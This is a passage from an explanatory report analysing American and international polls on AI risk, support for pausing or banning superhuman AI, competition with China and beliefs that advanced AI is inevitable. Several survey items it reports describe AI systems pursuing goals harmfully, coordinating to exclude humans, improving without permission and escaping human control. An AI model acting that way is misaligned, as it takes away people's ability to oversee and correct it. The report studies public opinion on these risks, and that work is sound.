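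Some people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Her suspicion is more plausible for executives than for a researcher who has just given up his job. Coxon wrote that senior people soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Samuel Marks, who was still at Anthropic, partly supported this, writing that concern there generally rises with seniority. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, so most of the public has to decide whether to believe these accounts.

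### What the September polls found

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, less than a week after Coxon resigned. It asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Most of the remaining 15% or so probably weren't sure.

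*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from Common Dreams, quotes Politico's summary of the result, "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure includes everyone who answered "moderate", and falls to 37% without them. People give answers like "moderate" when they have no settled view and don't want to sound complacent, so Landymore's "terrified" is too strong for much of the 63%.

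It is also unclear what size of risk people had in mind. A respondent could reasonably call a one in ten chance of extinction moderate, significant or even small, so the poll can't show how many Americans agree with Hubinger's figure. But only about one in five respondents dismissed the danger, while 37% gave one of the two gravest answers.

Voters of both parties worried about the danger. In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17% chose "almost certain". The groups differed most on "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Their leaders were further apart. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a bill that month to ban superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America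 to lead the AI race.

Public First reports a margin of error of 2.2 points. As with the Future of Life Institute's poll, that is the margin for a simple random sample, so the true one is probably wider. The main results would still hold with a margin of 4 points.

On Quinnipiac's September question about human survival, 38% were very concerned, while only 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 38% is a better count of people who take the danger seriously than the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned. It is almost the same as Politico's 37%, but the two polls used different methods and wording, so the match may be a coincidence.

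Polls taken before September differed widely on how many people expected AI to cause human extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a Yahoo and YouGov poll from autumn 2025. It found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that people would become unable to control it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely. Fear of AI is unlikely to have halved in those months, since other polls showed opinion getting more negative. Most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked and whom they reached, so neither figure can serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of the September warnings.

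In the Reuters and Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. The figure matches Quinnipiac's, but serious harm could include cyber attacks or mass unemployment, so a person could share this worry without believing that AI threatens human survival. The Straits Times reports that most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards.

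In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the companies' leaders (45% none at all and 29% not so much), while 21% had some and 3% a lot. In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people tended to doubt the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, though very few wanted to stop AI completely.

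Distrust of AI leaders didn't make most people dismiss their warnings. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. A person can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits to a danger, because the admission seems to go against its interest. The poll asked separately whether the leaders were sincere and whether they were right.

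### The Future of Life Institute survey

The September questions were short and were asked during intense news coverage. The Future of Life Institute's survey, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, was longer and came almost a year earlier. Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level AI and superhuman AI, which named companies working towards each, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each description ended with a note that people disagree about whether to develop the technology. According to the description of expert-level AI, supporters expected "many benefits" and critics warned of "significant risks". For superhuman AI, the wording was "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

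Respondents then rated each possible risk on a list, from a very good reason not to develop the technology to a very bad one. Bryson Gillette reports the share who called each a very or somewhat good reason.

| Risk of expert-level AI | Good reason | Risk of superhuman AI | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
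| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% | AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| AI systems coordinating and excluding humans | 63% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% | Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | 65% |
| Mass unemployment | 61% | Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Systems improving without human permission | 59% | Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

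The scores vary surprisingly little. Extinction got 66% and a change in society's values got 61%, although extinction would end everything people care about and a change in values might even be welcome. If respondents had weighed each risk separately, the scores should have varied much more. Many probably gave similar answers to every item based on their general feeling about AI. The institute points out that its top reasons involved extinction, loss of human control and concentrated power, but the gaps are too small for the ranking to show much about which dangers matter most to people.

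Between 20% and 25% of respondents called each risk a bad reason not to develop the technology. Some of them may have thought the risk wasn't real, and others that it was real but worth taking.

Half of the respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person can believe this and still think that good safeguards would remove the danger.

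When asked to choose what should happen, 56% wanted expert-level AI never developed, or developed only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI the figure was 64%. Bryson Gillette calls these people "not bought in". Another 17% wanted the development of expert-level AI to follow normal business processes or go as quickly as possible, and 16% wanted this for superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's summary puts the expert-level figure at just under one in ten, which doesn't match the 17% in its detailed breakdown, so the size of this group is somewhat uncertain. On either figure, it is far smaller than the 56% who were not bought in.

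The 56% and 64% each combine people who want a permanent ban with a larger group who would accept the technology once it was shown to be safe. For superhuman AI, 30% said never, which leaves about 34% in the second group. For expert-level AI, the Future of Life Institute gives 17% for never and 40% for a halt until proof of safety, a total of 57%, one point off Bryson Gillette's figure. In practice, both groups may want the same thing for years to come, since Hubinger, who works on this problem, says that nobody at his company yet has a plan that would meet the safety condition for superintelligence.

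People who wanted superhuman AI held back were somewhat older and more likely to be women than adults overall, but their political views were similar. Those content to let development continue were 66% male, and 39% of them were under 35.

The survey's obvious weakness is that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, paid for it and controlled what people read beforehand. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, co-founder Anthony Aguirre complains that AI companies never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and says that the institute did ask.

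The description could have pushed answers towards caution in several ways. Many respondents had probably never heard the prediction that superhuman AI might follow within months or weeks, which makes the technology sound uncontrollable. They also read that developing the technology was controversial. Each description ended with the critics' warning, so it was freshest in respondents' minds.

Bryson Gillette's survey also gave respondents the case for advanced AI, which makes it less likely that the sponsor rigged the result. It listed seven benefits and six risks of expert-level AI, and six of each for superhuman AI. The benefits included curing diseases and ending scarcity. Majorities called every benefit a good reason to go ahead, but most respondents still wanted to wait.

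This answers the charge of one-sidedness, but the description may still have affected the answers. Balanced information can change opinions, especially on a subject that people have barely considered, so the 64% may be higher or lower than it would have been without the description. The best test would be to give a random half of the sample no description and compare the halves. Without that test, the survey shows what Americans think shortly after reading a description of superhuman AI worded by its opponents.

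### The AIMS survey on banning AI smarter than humans

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people view the moral standing of AI, got a similar result in 2023 without giving respondents any description. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a nationally representative online survey of American adults. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 63% supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train it. The Future of Life Institute's figure for superhuman AI two years later was 64%, although the questions differ. A ban is stricter than "not until proven safe", so judging by the wording, the AIMS respondents supported the more restrictive policy.

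Respondents may have had different things in mind, however. AIMS did not define its terms, and 34% thought artificial general intelligence already existed in 2023. For them, a ban might have meant stopping better versions of ChatGPT rather than preventing a future machine.

AIMS also contains evidence that its wording encouraged people to agree. When the institute asked whether people supported government regulation to slow AI, 71% did. When it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% did, so no more than 63% could have been in favour. The gap of at least 8 points probably comes from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements. If this tendency raised support for the ban by as much, true support would be about 55%, a much narrower majority.

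The survey found more support for global bans on sentient AI (70%), AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%) than for a ban on smarter-than-human AI (63%). Fear of losing control to a superior intelligence can't explain why more people would ban hybrids than smarter-than-human AI. Some of the 63% probably reflects a general willingness to prohibit technologies that sound unnatural.

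In 2023, 48% of AIMS respondents were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 52% were concerned about the possibility that it would end the human race. A March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute found only 37% concerned about AI ending the human race. A 15-point fall would go against nearly every other trend from those years, so the two polls probably differ in their samples or answer options.

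Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the same data to study who supports softer restrictions, such as slowing development, and who supports outright bans. People who saw more risk were more likely to support both. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions, and people who trusted the government were more likely to. The data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether distrust leads people to want restrictions or whether both come from a general wariness of AI.

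Only 23% of AIMS respondents trusted the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted AI creators to control all current and future versions of an AI. If Bullock and colleagues are right, this distrust helps the case for holding AI back, while distrust of government weakens it, because officials would have to enforce a ban. Pew found that most Americans doubt the government will regulate AI effectively. Someone who fears the companies and doubts the regulators may therefore want advanced AI held back without believing that anybody will do it.

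## The view that development should go on

Most Americans who worry about AI don't want to stop it. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, most people thought the United States needs to develop AI to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China. Most also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and more workers expected it to make their jobs easier than harder. But overall, the public thought AI creates more problems than it solves and wanted to slow it down.

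A small minority of Americans would let companies build even superhuman AI under present conditions. Many more worry about AI but want its benefits enough to accept further development if it is slower or under stricter rules.

### The case for developing AI

People who want to hold AI back say that a cure would still be valuable if it came ten years late. Supporters of development answer that it would not help the people who die in those ten years, so a pause would also lead to deaths, even though nobody can identify who would die.

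The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much a delay would reduce the danger. Suppose the chance of AI killing everyone is 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, and a ten-year pause would cut it to 9%. Counting only people alive now, the pause would save 1% of about 8 billion lives on average, or 80 million. Roughly 600 million people die in a decade from all causes, so AI would have to prevent more than one in eight of those deaths for the pause to lose more lives than it saved. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, and the pause again removes a tenth of it, the pause saves only 800,000 lives on average, and even modest medical progress would save more. People who agree about the value of medicine can therefore disagree about a pause because they estimate the danger differently.

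Time also matters to the economic argument, because growth compounds. An extra percentage point of growth each year would leave an economy about a fifth larger after 20 years, with more money for wages, pensions and hospitals. The argument is weaker on who would get that money. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and a larger economy does little to help someone who has lost their income and gets no share of the gains.

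The argument about China applies even if AI is dangerous. If American companies stop and Chinese companies carry on, the world still faces whatever dangers advanced AI brings, and the United States has less influence over them. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down for this reason. The argument depends on China not slowing down too, though people who favour an international agreement dispute this. It also depends on the leading country having some control over how the race ends, but being first to build superintelligence is no advantage if nobody knows how to control it.

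### The benefits people hope for

Medicine comes first in most polls that list AI's benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents rated possible benefits in the same way as they rated risks. The table, from Bryson Gillette, gives the share who called each benefit a good reason to develop the technology.

| Benefit of expert-level AI | Good reason | Benefit of superhuman AI | Good reason |
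|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | 83% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
| Accelerating economic growth | 70% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Ending disease, aging and death | 58% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Enabling space exploration and colonization | 56% |
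| Competing with other countries | 60% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |
| Creating new institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

The benefits of expert-level AI scored between 57% and 83%, a much wider range than the 59% to 64% for its risks. Respondents seem to have judged each benefit separately, and they cared far more about cures than about new institutions.

The scores for superhuman AI are lower, but the two lists share only one item, competing with other countries, which scored almost the same on both (60% and 59%). Nearly everybody wants to cure diseases, but 22% called ending disease, aging and death a bad reason to develop superhuman AI, probably because some people find the idea of abolishing death disturbing. The lower scores may therefore reflect the stranger benefits on that list as much as doubts about superhuman AI itself.

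Medicine also ranks near the top of the benefits people see in AI when polls don't first describe advanced AI to them. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, while for the economy the figures were 19% and 38%. When the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters to choose up to two benefits of AI that mattered most to them personally, 33% picked better medical or scientific research.

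People are also more likely to call AI good for themselves than for society. The Pulse of NH reports that in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society. Republicans were the most favourable, at 57% and 51%. Few people felt strongly, and only 2% thought AI was extremely good for society. About a third (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

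### Competition with China

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents to a June 2026 survey called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. So did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

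In the same survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was more advanced, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People could want faster development because they fear losing a lead or because they fear never catching up, and Pew's question about leadership doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) suggests more support for U.S. leadership than Pew's 43%. Adding the people who chose "somewhat" would raise Pew's figure to 77%, also a majority. So whether most Americans want their country to lead depends partly on which answers the pollster counts.

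Americans rank other priorities for AI above competition with China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the idea that Americans must build AI simply because China is building it.

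When Narrative Strategies asked voters to choose, 25% wanted the country to move quickly on AI to lead the world, and 68% wanted it to move carefully. Other questions that set safety against a lead over China have produced much closer results, because the answers depend heavily on the wording.

### People who accept development as it is

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17% of respondents accepted the current course for expert-level AI and 16% accepted it for superhuman AI. These are the clearest supporters of development, and Bryson Gillette calls them "bought in". Another 22% took an in-between position on expert-level AI, and 16% did so on superhuman AI.

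Of the people who supported expert-level AI, 64% were men, 34% were under 35 and 45% were Republicans. About a third lived in big cities, one in five worked in technology, and 40% used AI tools daily. A third described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. Supporters were likely to think that technology companies should decide how to develop AI, whereas people who wanted AI development held back often trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

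The profile is based on only about 340 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The high share of men is well outside that margin, but the share under 35, at 34%, may not differ much from the share among all adults. The number who worked in technology matters more, because these people may see the benefits more clearly and also stand to gain from development. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%.

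The minority content with the present course is larger on other measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 35% thought AI was developing at about the right speed (27%) or too slowly (8%). That question was about AI in general. A person can be happy with the pace of chatbots and still not want a company to build superhuman AI whenever it likes, so the 35% and the 16% may both be accurate.

### The Public First surveys

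Public First, which ran Politico's September 2026 poll on the risk to humanity, has also published surveys on AI with industry-friendly backing. Daniel Castro wrote the foreword to the 2024 edition of its *What does the public think about AI?* He directs the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies and generally opposes heavy regulation. Castro wrote that the country must stay at the frontier of AI and build public support for doing so. For the 2024 edition, Public First ran four polls of adults across the United States and Britain and reported the two countries separately.

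These American results are more than two years old and predate the events of 2026. In 2024, 23% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. People most often named faster scientific progress and higher productivity as important benefits. Even then, when polling was friendlier to AI, only 7% thought it was likely to raise workers' wages.

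Public First also tested how conditions would affect support for using AI to diagnose patients. Without any conditions, 37% supported it. Support rose to 61% if patients could choose whether to use it, and to 70% if a human doctor double-checked the result. Two-thirds opposed it if patients had no choice.

People disliked only three of the policies that Public First listed in 2024: a new tax on the use of AI, more government funding for AI research, and a ban on new AI research. Someone who opposes both the ban and the funding presumably wants companies to continue their research but doesn't want taxpayers to pay to speed it up.

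The 2025 edition of *What does the public think about AI?*, a set of Public First slides on the United States, found that more people expected AI to make things better than worse. Accelerating science was again among the biggest expected benefits, and few people expected higher wages. Americans were torn over whether slowing AI was possible and whether it would be worth doing if China took the lead. Trump voters were more likely to support slowing research, while Democrats wanted stronger safety nets.

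The optimistic balance in 2025 conflicts with other polls. In August 2025, YouGov found that 25% of Americans thought AI's benefits to society outweighed its drawbacks and 36% thought the reverse. Public First asked about a range of personal and social effects, some of which, such as health, attract more optimism than a single question about society. The think tank's involvement could also have influenced which topics the survey covered, though it didn't stop Public First from publishing unwelcome results, such as the 23%.

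### Countries where optimism is common

Excitement about AI is common in parts of Asia and Latin America. The polling company Ipsos surveys attitudes to AI around the world each year, and its 2026 survey covered 32 countries. It reports the shares of people in each region who felt excited and nervous about products and services that use AI (Ipsos, 2026). Respondents could report both feelings.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
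|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

People in Asia were about as nervous as people in Europe but much more excited. People in North America were the least excited and the most nervous. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may explain some of the pattern. Where it is stronger, people report more excitement and more nervousness, and the two figures for Asia add up to 116%. But acquiescence would also have raised nervousness in Asia, so it can't easily explain a 25-point lead over Europe in excitement alone.

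Countries within a region also differ. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% excited, close to the North American figures. Washinmura's *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) found that 47% of Japanese respondents were excited and 31% anxious. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) ranks several Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic and reports that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to profoundly change their lives within five years. That figure doesn't measure whether people welcome the change, since many anxious people would also expect it.

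Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose in many countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2026, however, Ipsos found that this share had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both years.

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) shows an even wider gap. The public relations firm surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025, asking whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI and, separately, whether they trusted AI.

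| Country | Embrace | Reject | Trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 10% | 87% |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% | 67% |
| Britain | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| United States | 17% | 49% | 32% |
| Germany | 16% | 42% | 39% |

China was the only one of the five where a majority embraced AI. Even there, more than a third did neither.

The polling company Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know, so if those countries are close to the 35% average, only about a fifth were positive.

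Pew's surveys show less enthusiasm everywhere. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, not including China, and offers the same three answers as Pew's American surveys. In the typical country, 16% of adults were more excited than concerned and 42% were equally excited and concerned. The more excited group was not the largest in any country. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. Brazil's result is surprising because Edelman found more Brazilians embracing AI than rejecting it.

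*Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) found that 92% of people in ten European countries agreed that AI requires careful management, almost the same share as in the United States. The wording encourages agreement, but the researchers had asked a similar question in earlier years and found that the share was rising.

### Why countries differ

Income is the most common explanation. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI. People in poorer countries may have more to gain from a cheap tutor or medical adviser, and where the economy is growing quickly, they may have seen living standards rise as new technology arrived. However, the same article places South Korea and Israel, both wealthy, at the optimistic end with India and Nigeria. Growth doesn't explain every case either, since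 Japan has grown slowly for decades and its people are more excited than anxious about AI.

Within countries, though, richer people are often less pessimistic than poorer ones. Edelman asked people whether they would benefit from generative AI or be left behind. In the United States, 65% of people in the bottom quarter of incomes thought people like them would be left behind, compared with 47% in the top quarter. In China the figures were 36% and 21%. If being richer made people pessimistic, rich Americans should worry more than poor ones, so something else that rich countries tend to share must explain at least part of the gap between countries.

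Trust may help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) attributes American pessimism to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful. Edelman's results fit this explanation. In China, 83% of people trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 54% in Brazil and 27% in the United States. Trust in AI itself is a poorer test, because people who embrace AI tend to trust it, and questions about trusting and embracing AI may measure almost the same feeling.

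Trust in government is harder to test. Edelman found that 38% of Brazilians and 24% of Americans trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, a difference in the expected direction. But it didn't ask that question in China, where the explanation would matter most. People there may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, so some of their apparent enthusiasm could be caution about what to tell a pollster, although nobody has measured how much.

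Individuals who fear for jobs tend to view AI less favorably. Across Edelman's five countries, 50% of employees who thought AI was making their job more secure embraced it, compared with 21% of those who thought it was making their job less secure. CBS likewise found that Americans who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. These results don't show which comes first, since people who already dislike AI may be quicker to expect it to destroy jobs.

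Job fears explain differences between countries less well. Ipsos found that Americans were among the gloomiest about AI's effect on the job market and the most likely to expect it to harm their country's economy. Yet American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are calmer because large AI job losses haven't reached them. But Edelman found that Germans were almost as likely as Americans to reject AI, which weakens that explanation.

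Sampling explains some of the gap. Edelman and Ipsos interview people online, and Ipsos warns that its samples in poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Pew uses random samples and interviews people in person in countries where many are offline. This could be why half of Brazilians in Pew's survey were mainly concerned about AI, while those in Edelman's leaned towards it. The two surveys also asked different questions, so sampling may not be the whole reason.

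Online samples matter because they miss people who know less about AI. According to Pew's results in The Living Library, only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that people who have heard a lot about AI are often more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of this group were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

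To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that 14% of a country's people have heard a lot about AI, that the rest have heard a little, and that each group feels the same about AI as South Koreans who have heard as much. Then about 22% of the population is more excited than concerned. If 60% of an online sample have heard a lot, the result rises to 31%. That 9-point error could change Brazil's place in a ranking, but it is much smaller than the 37-point gap between China and the United States in Edelman's survey. Sampling also can't explain the optimism in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, where nearly everyone is online.

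## The view that advanced AI will come whatever people want

Many people expect advanced AI to arrive whether or not they want it. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI held back and 67% expected somebody to develop it, so at least 31% gave both answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, expressed a similar view in an October 2026 Los Angeles Times report. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve."

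Theusch could have meant that companies will build more powerful AI, that nobody could stop them, or only that he can't. People who call AI inevitable may be making any of five claims:

- Someone will build advanced AI. This is a forecast, and it can come true even if people could have chosen otherwise. A woman can be sure that her brother will never give up smoking without thinking it impossible.
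- Nobody can stop it. This is a claim about what is possible, and it is much harder to establish.
- One country would achieve nothing by stopping, because others would carry on. Countries might still be able to stop together.
- No individual can avoid AI. This is mostly about AI that already exists, such as the summaries that search engines put above their results, and it could be true even if nobody ever builds AGI.
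- People should therefore accept AI. This is a judgement about what to do, and a forecast alone can't support it. People who know that a flood is coming still build walls.

### Forecasts that someone will build it

In a Bryson Gillette survey, 75% of respondents expected expert-level AI to be developed and 15% expected something to prevent it. Half of all respondents expected it to be developed with minimal safeguards, and a plurality expected the same of superhuman AI.

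The firm also scored people on how well they knew what AI can and can't do now. The table shows the forecasts by score, leaving out people who weren't sure.

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expert-level AI: developed | Expert-level AI: prevented | Superhuman AI: developed | Superhuman AI: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 15% | 67% | 23% |
| High score | 86% | 8% | 77% | 15% |
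| Moderate score | 74% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| Low score | 59% | 26% | 54% | 31% |

People who knew more about AI's present abilities were more likely to expect both kinds. But among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59% expected superhuman AI, and 36% expected something to prevent it, a larger share than in any other group the firm lists. Some of them probably know less than they think, since the firm found that people who claim the most experience with AI often answer like people with low scores. People who know about AI therefore make this forecast too, although knowing what AI can do today is little help in predicting what governments will do about it.

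These figures measure what people expect to happen, not whether they believe people can stop superhuman AI. The 23% who expected something to prevent it include some who thought technical progress would fall short and others who thought governments would step in. The 67% who expected companies to build it may include people who think politicians could stop it but expect them to do nothing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. But when Public First surveyed Americans in 2025, just over 21% expected AGI before the end of the decade. ITIF hosted a presentation of that survey in May, according to its *How Americans Feel About AI and Why It Matters for Policy* (2025). The survey was only months older than the Future of Life Institute's,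 so news in between can't easily explain the gap. Bryson Gillette, which ran the Institute's survey, had just told respondents that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and it also let them answer that such AI already existed. Both may have raised the total. In Public First's 2024 survey, 55% expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier.

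### Whether anyone can slow it, and what China would do

In 2025, Public First found that Americans were torn over whether anyone can slow AI, and this held across party lines. This finding comes closest to measuring whether people think AI can be stopped. Anyone who thinks nobody can slow AI must also think nobody can stop it, but some people who think it can be slowed would still doubt that it can be stopped. The share who believe AI is unstoppable is therefore probably larger than the share who told Public First that nobody could slow it.

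If opinion on slowing AI was split roughly in half while three-quarters expected expert-level AI, many people must think a slowdown is possible but won't happen. Public First's result predates September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown. Their support may have convinced some people that a slowdown is possible, or convinced others that even the companies can't control the race.

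Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,741 voters. One voter called AI "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close". She also predicted huge unemployment and growing wealth for the rich, so she did not welcome a change she thought was irreversible.

Pollsters have asked about rivalry with China more often, but they usually ask whether people mind losing the lead, not whether an American halt would be pointless. Gallup found in 2025 that 85% of Americans agreed there was global competition over the most advanced AI. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules. Many respondents therefore accepted that countries are competing, a premise of the argument about China, but not its conclusion that the United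 States shouldn't slow down.

Public First got a much closer result in 2024 by mentioning a possible downside of responsible development. It asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, and 43% chose the frontier while 35% chose responsible development. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,118 Americans about the argument that "we" should have advanced AI before China does. It worded the argument five ways, and most people rejected every version, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

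None of these questions would identify people who believe that an American halt would change nothing, because such people might want the United States to keep going or might want it to stop anyway and have no part in the result. In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was ahead in AI. They have the most obvious reason to think a halt futile, since an American halt wouldn't stop the country they see as the leader, but Pew didn't ask them whether they thought so.

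### Avoiding AI, and accepting it

Most Americans feel they have little say over whether they encounter AI. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30% thought they had some, and 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%, while the share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%. The other 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

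Pew's question measures whether people think they can avoid AI, but it does not cover AGI. A person who cannot avoid a search engine's AI summaries may still think that governments could ban superintelligence.

In October 2025 Edelman asked people in five countries if they agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not. It reported the results separately for people who trusted AI and people who distrusted it.

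| Country | Agree, among people who distrust AI | Agree, among people who trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67% | 48% |
| Britain | 71% | 45% |
| Germany | 57% | 44% |
| Brazil | 51% | 49% |
| China | Too few to report | 85% |

In the three richer Western countries, people who distrusted AI were much more likely than those who trusted it to feel that it was being forced on them. In Brazil, the two groups barely differed. China's result is the strangest, because 87% of people there trusted AI. If 85% of those who trusted it felt that it was being forced on them, at least 74% of all Chinese respondents did. Since 54% embraced the growing use of AI, at least 28% must have both embraced it and felt that it was being forced on them.

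Part of the Chinese figure may come from a tendency to agree with survey statements, since Edelman asked people to agree or disagree with one and counted the top four points of a nine-point scale as agreement. "Forced" may also sound less harsh in translation. Even so, the overlap is too large to dismiss, so people who feel that AI is unavoidable don't always resent it.

In the United States, AI often does reach people whether they want it or not. Change Research found that many people who avoid AI complained about features that companies had added to search engines and other products without asking. One young man said he couldn't refuse Google's AI answers. But a woman in the same survey had changed her search engine and email provider to get away from AI, so people can sometimes avoid it if they go to the trouble. Richard Edelman (2025), in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*,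 concluded from his firm's poll that employees want their use of AI to be voluntary.

None of these polls measures the belief that people should accept AI because it is coming. The nearest questions are about whether it is right to create AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Neither statement mentions inevitability, and people on either side of the moral question could think AI is easy or impossible to stop.

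### Where people make the claim

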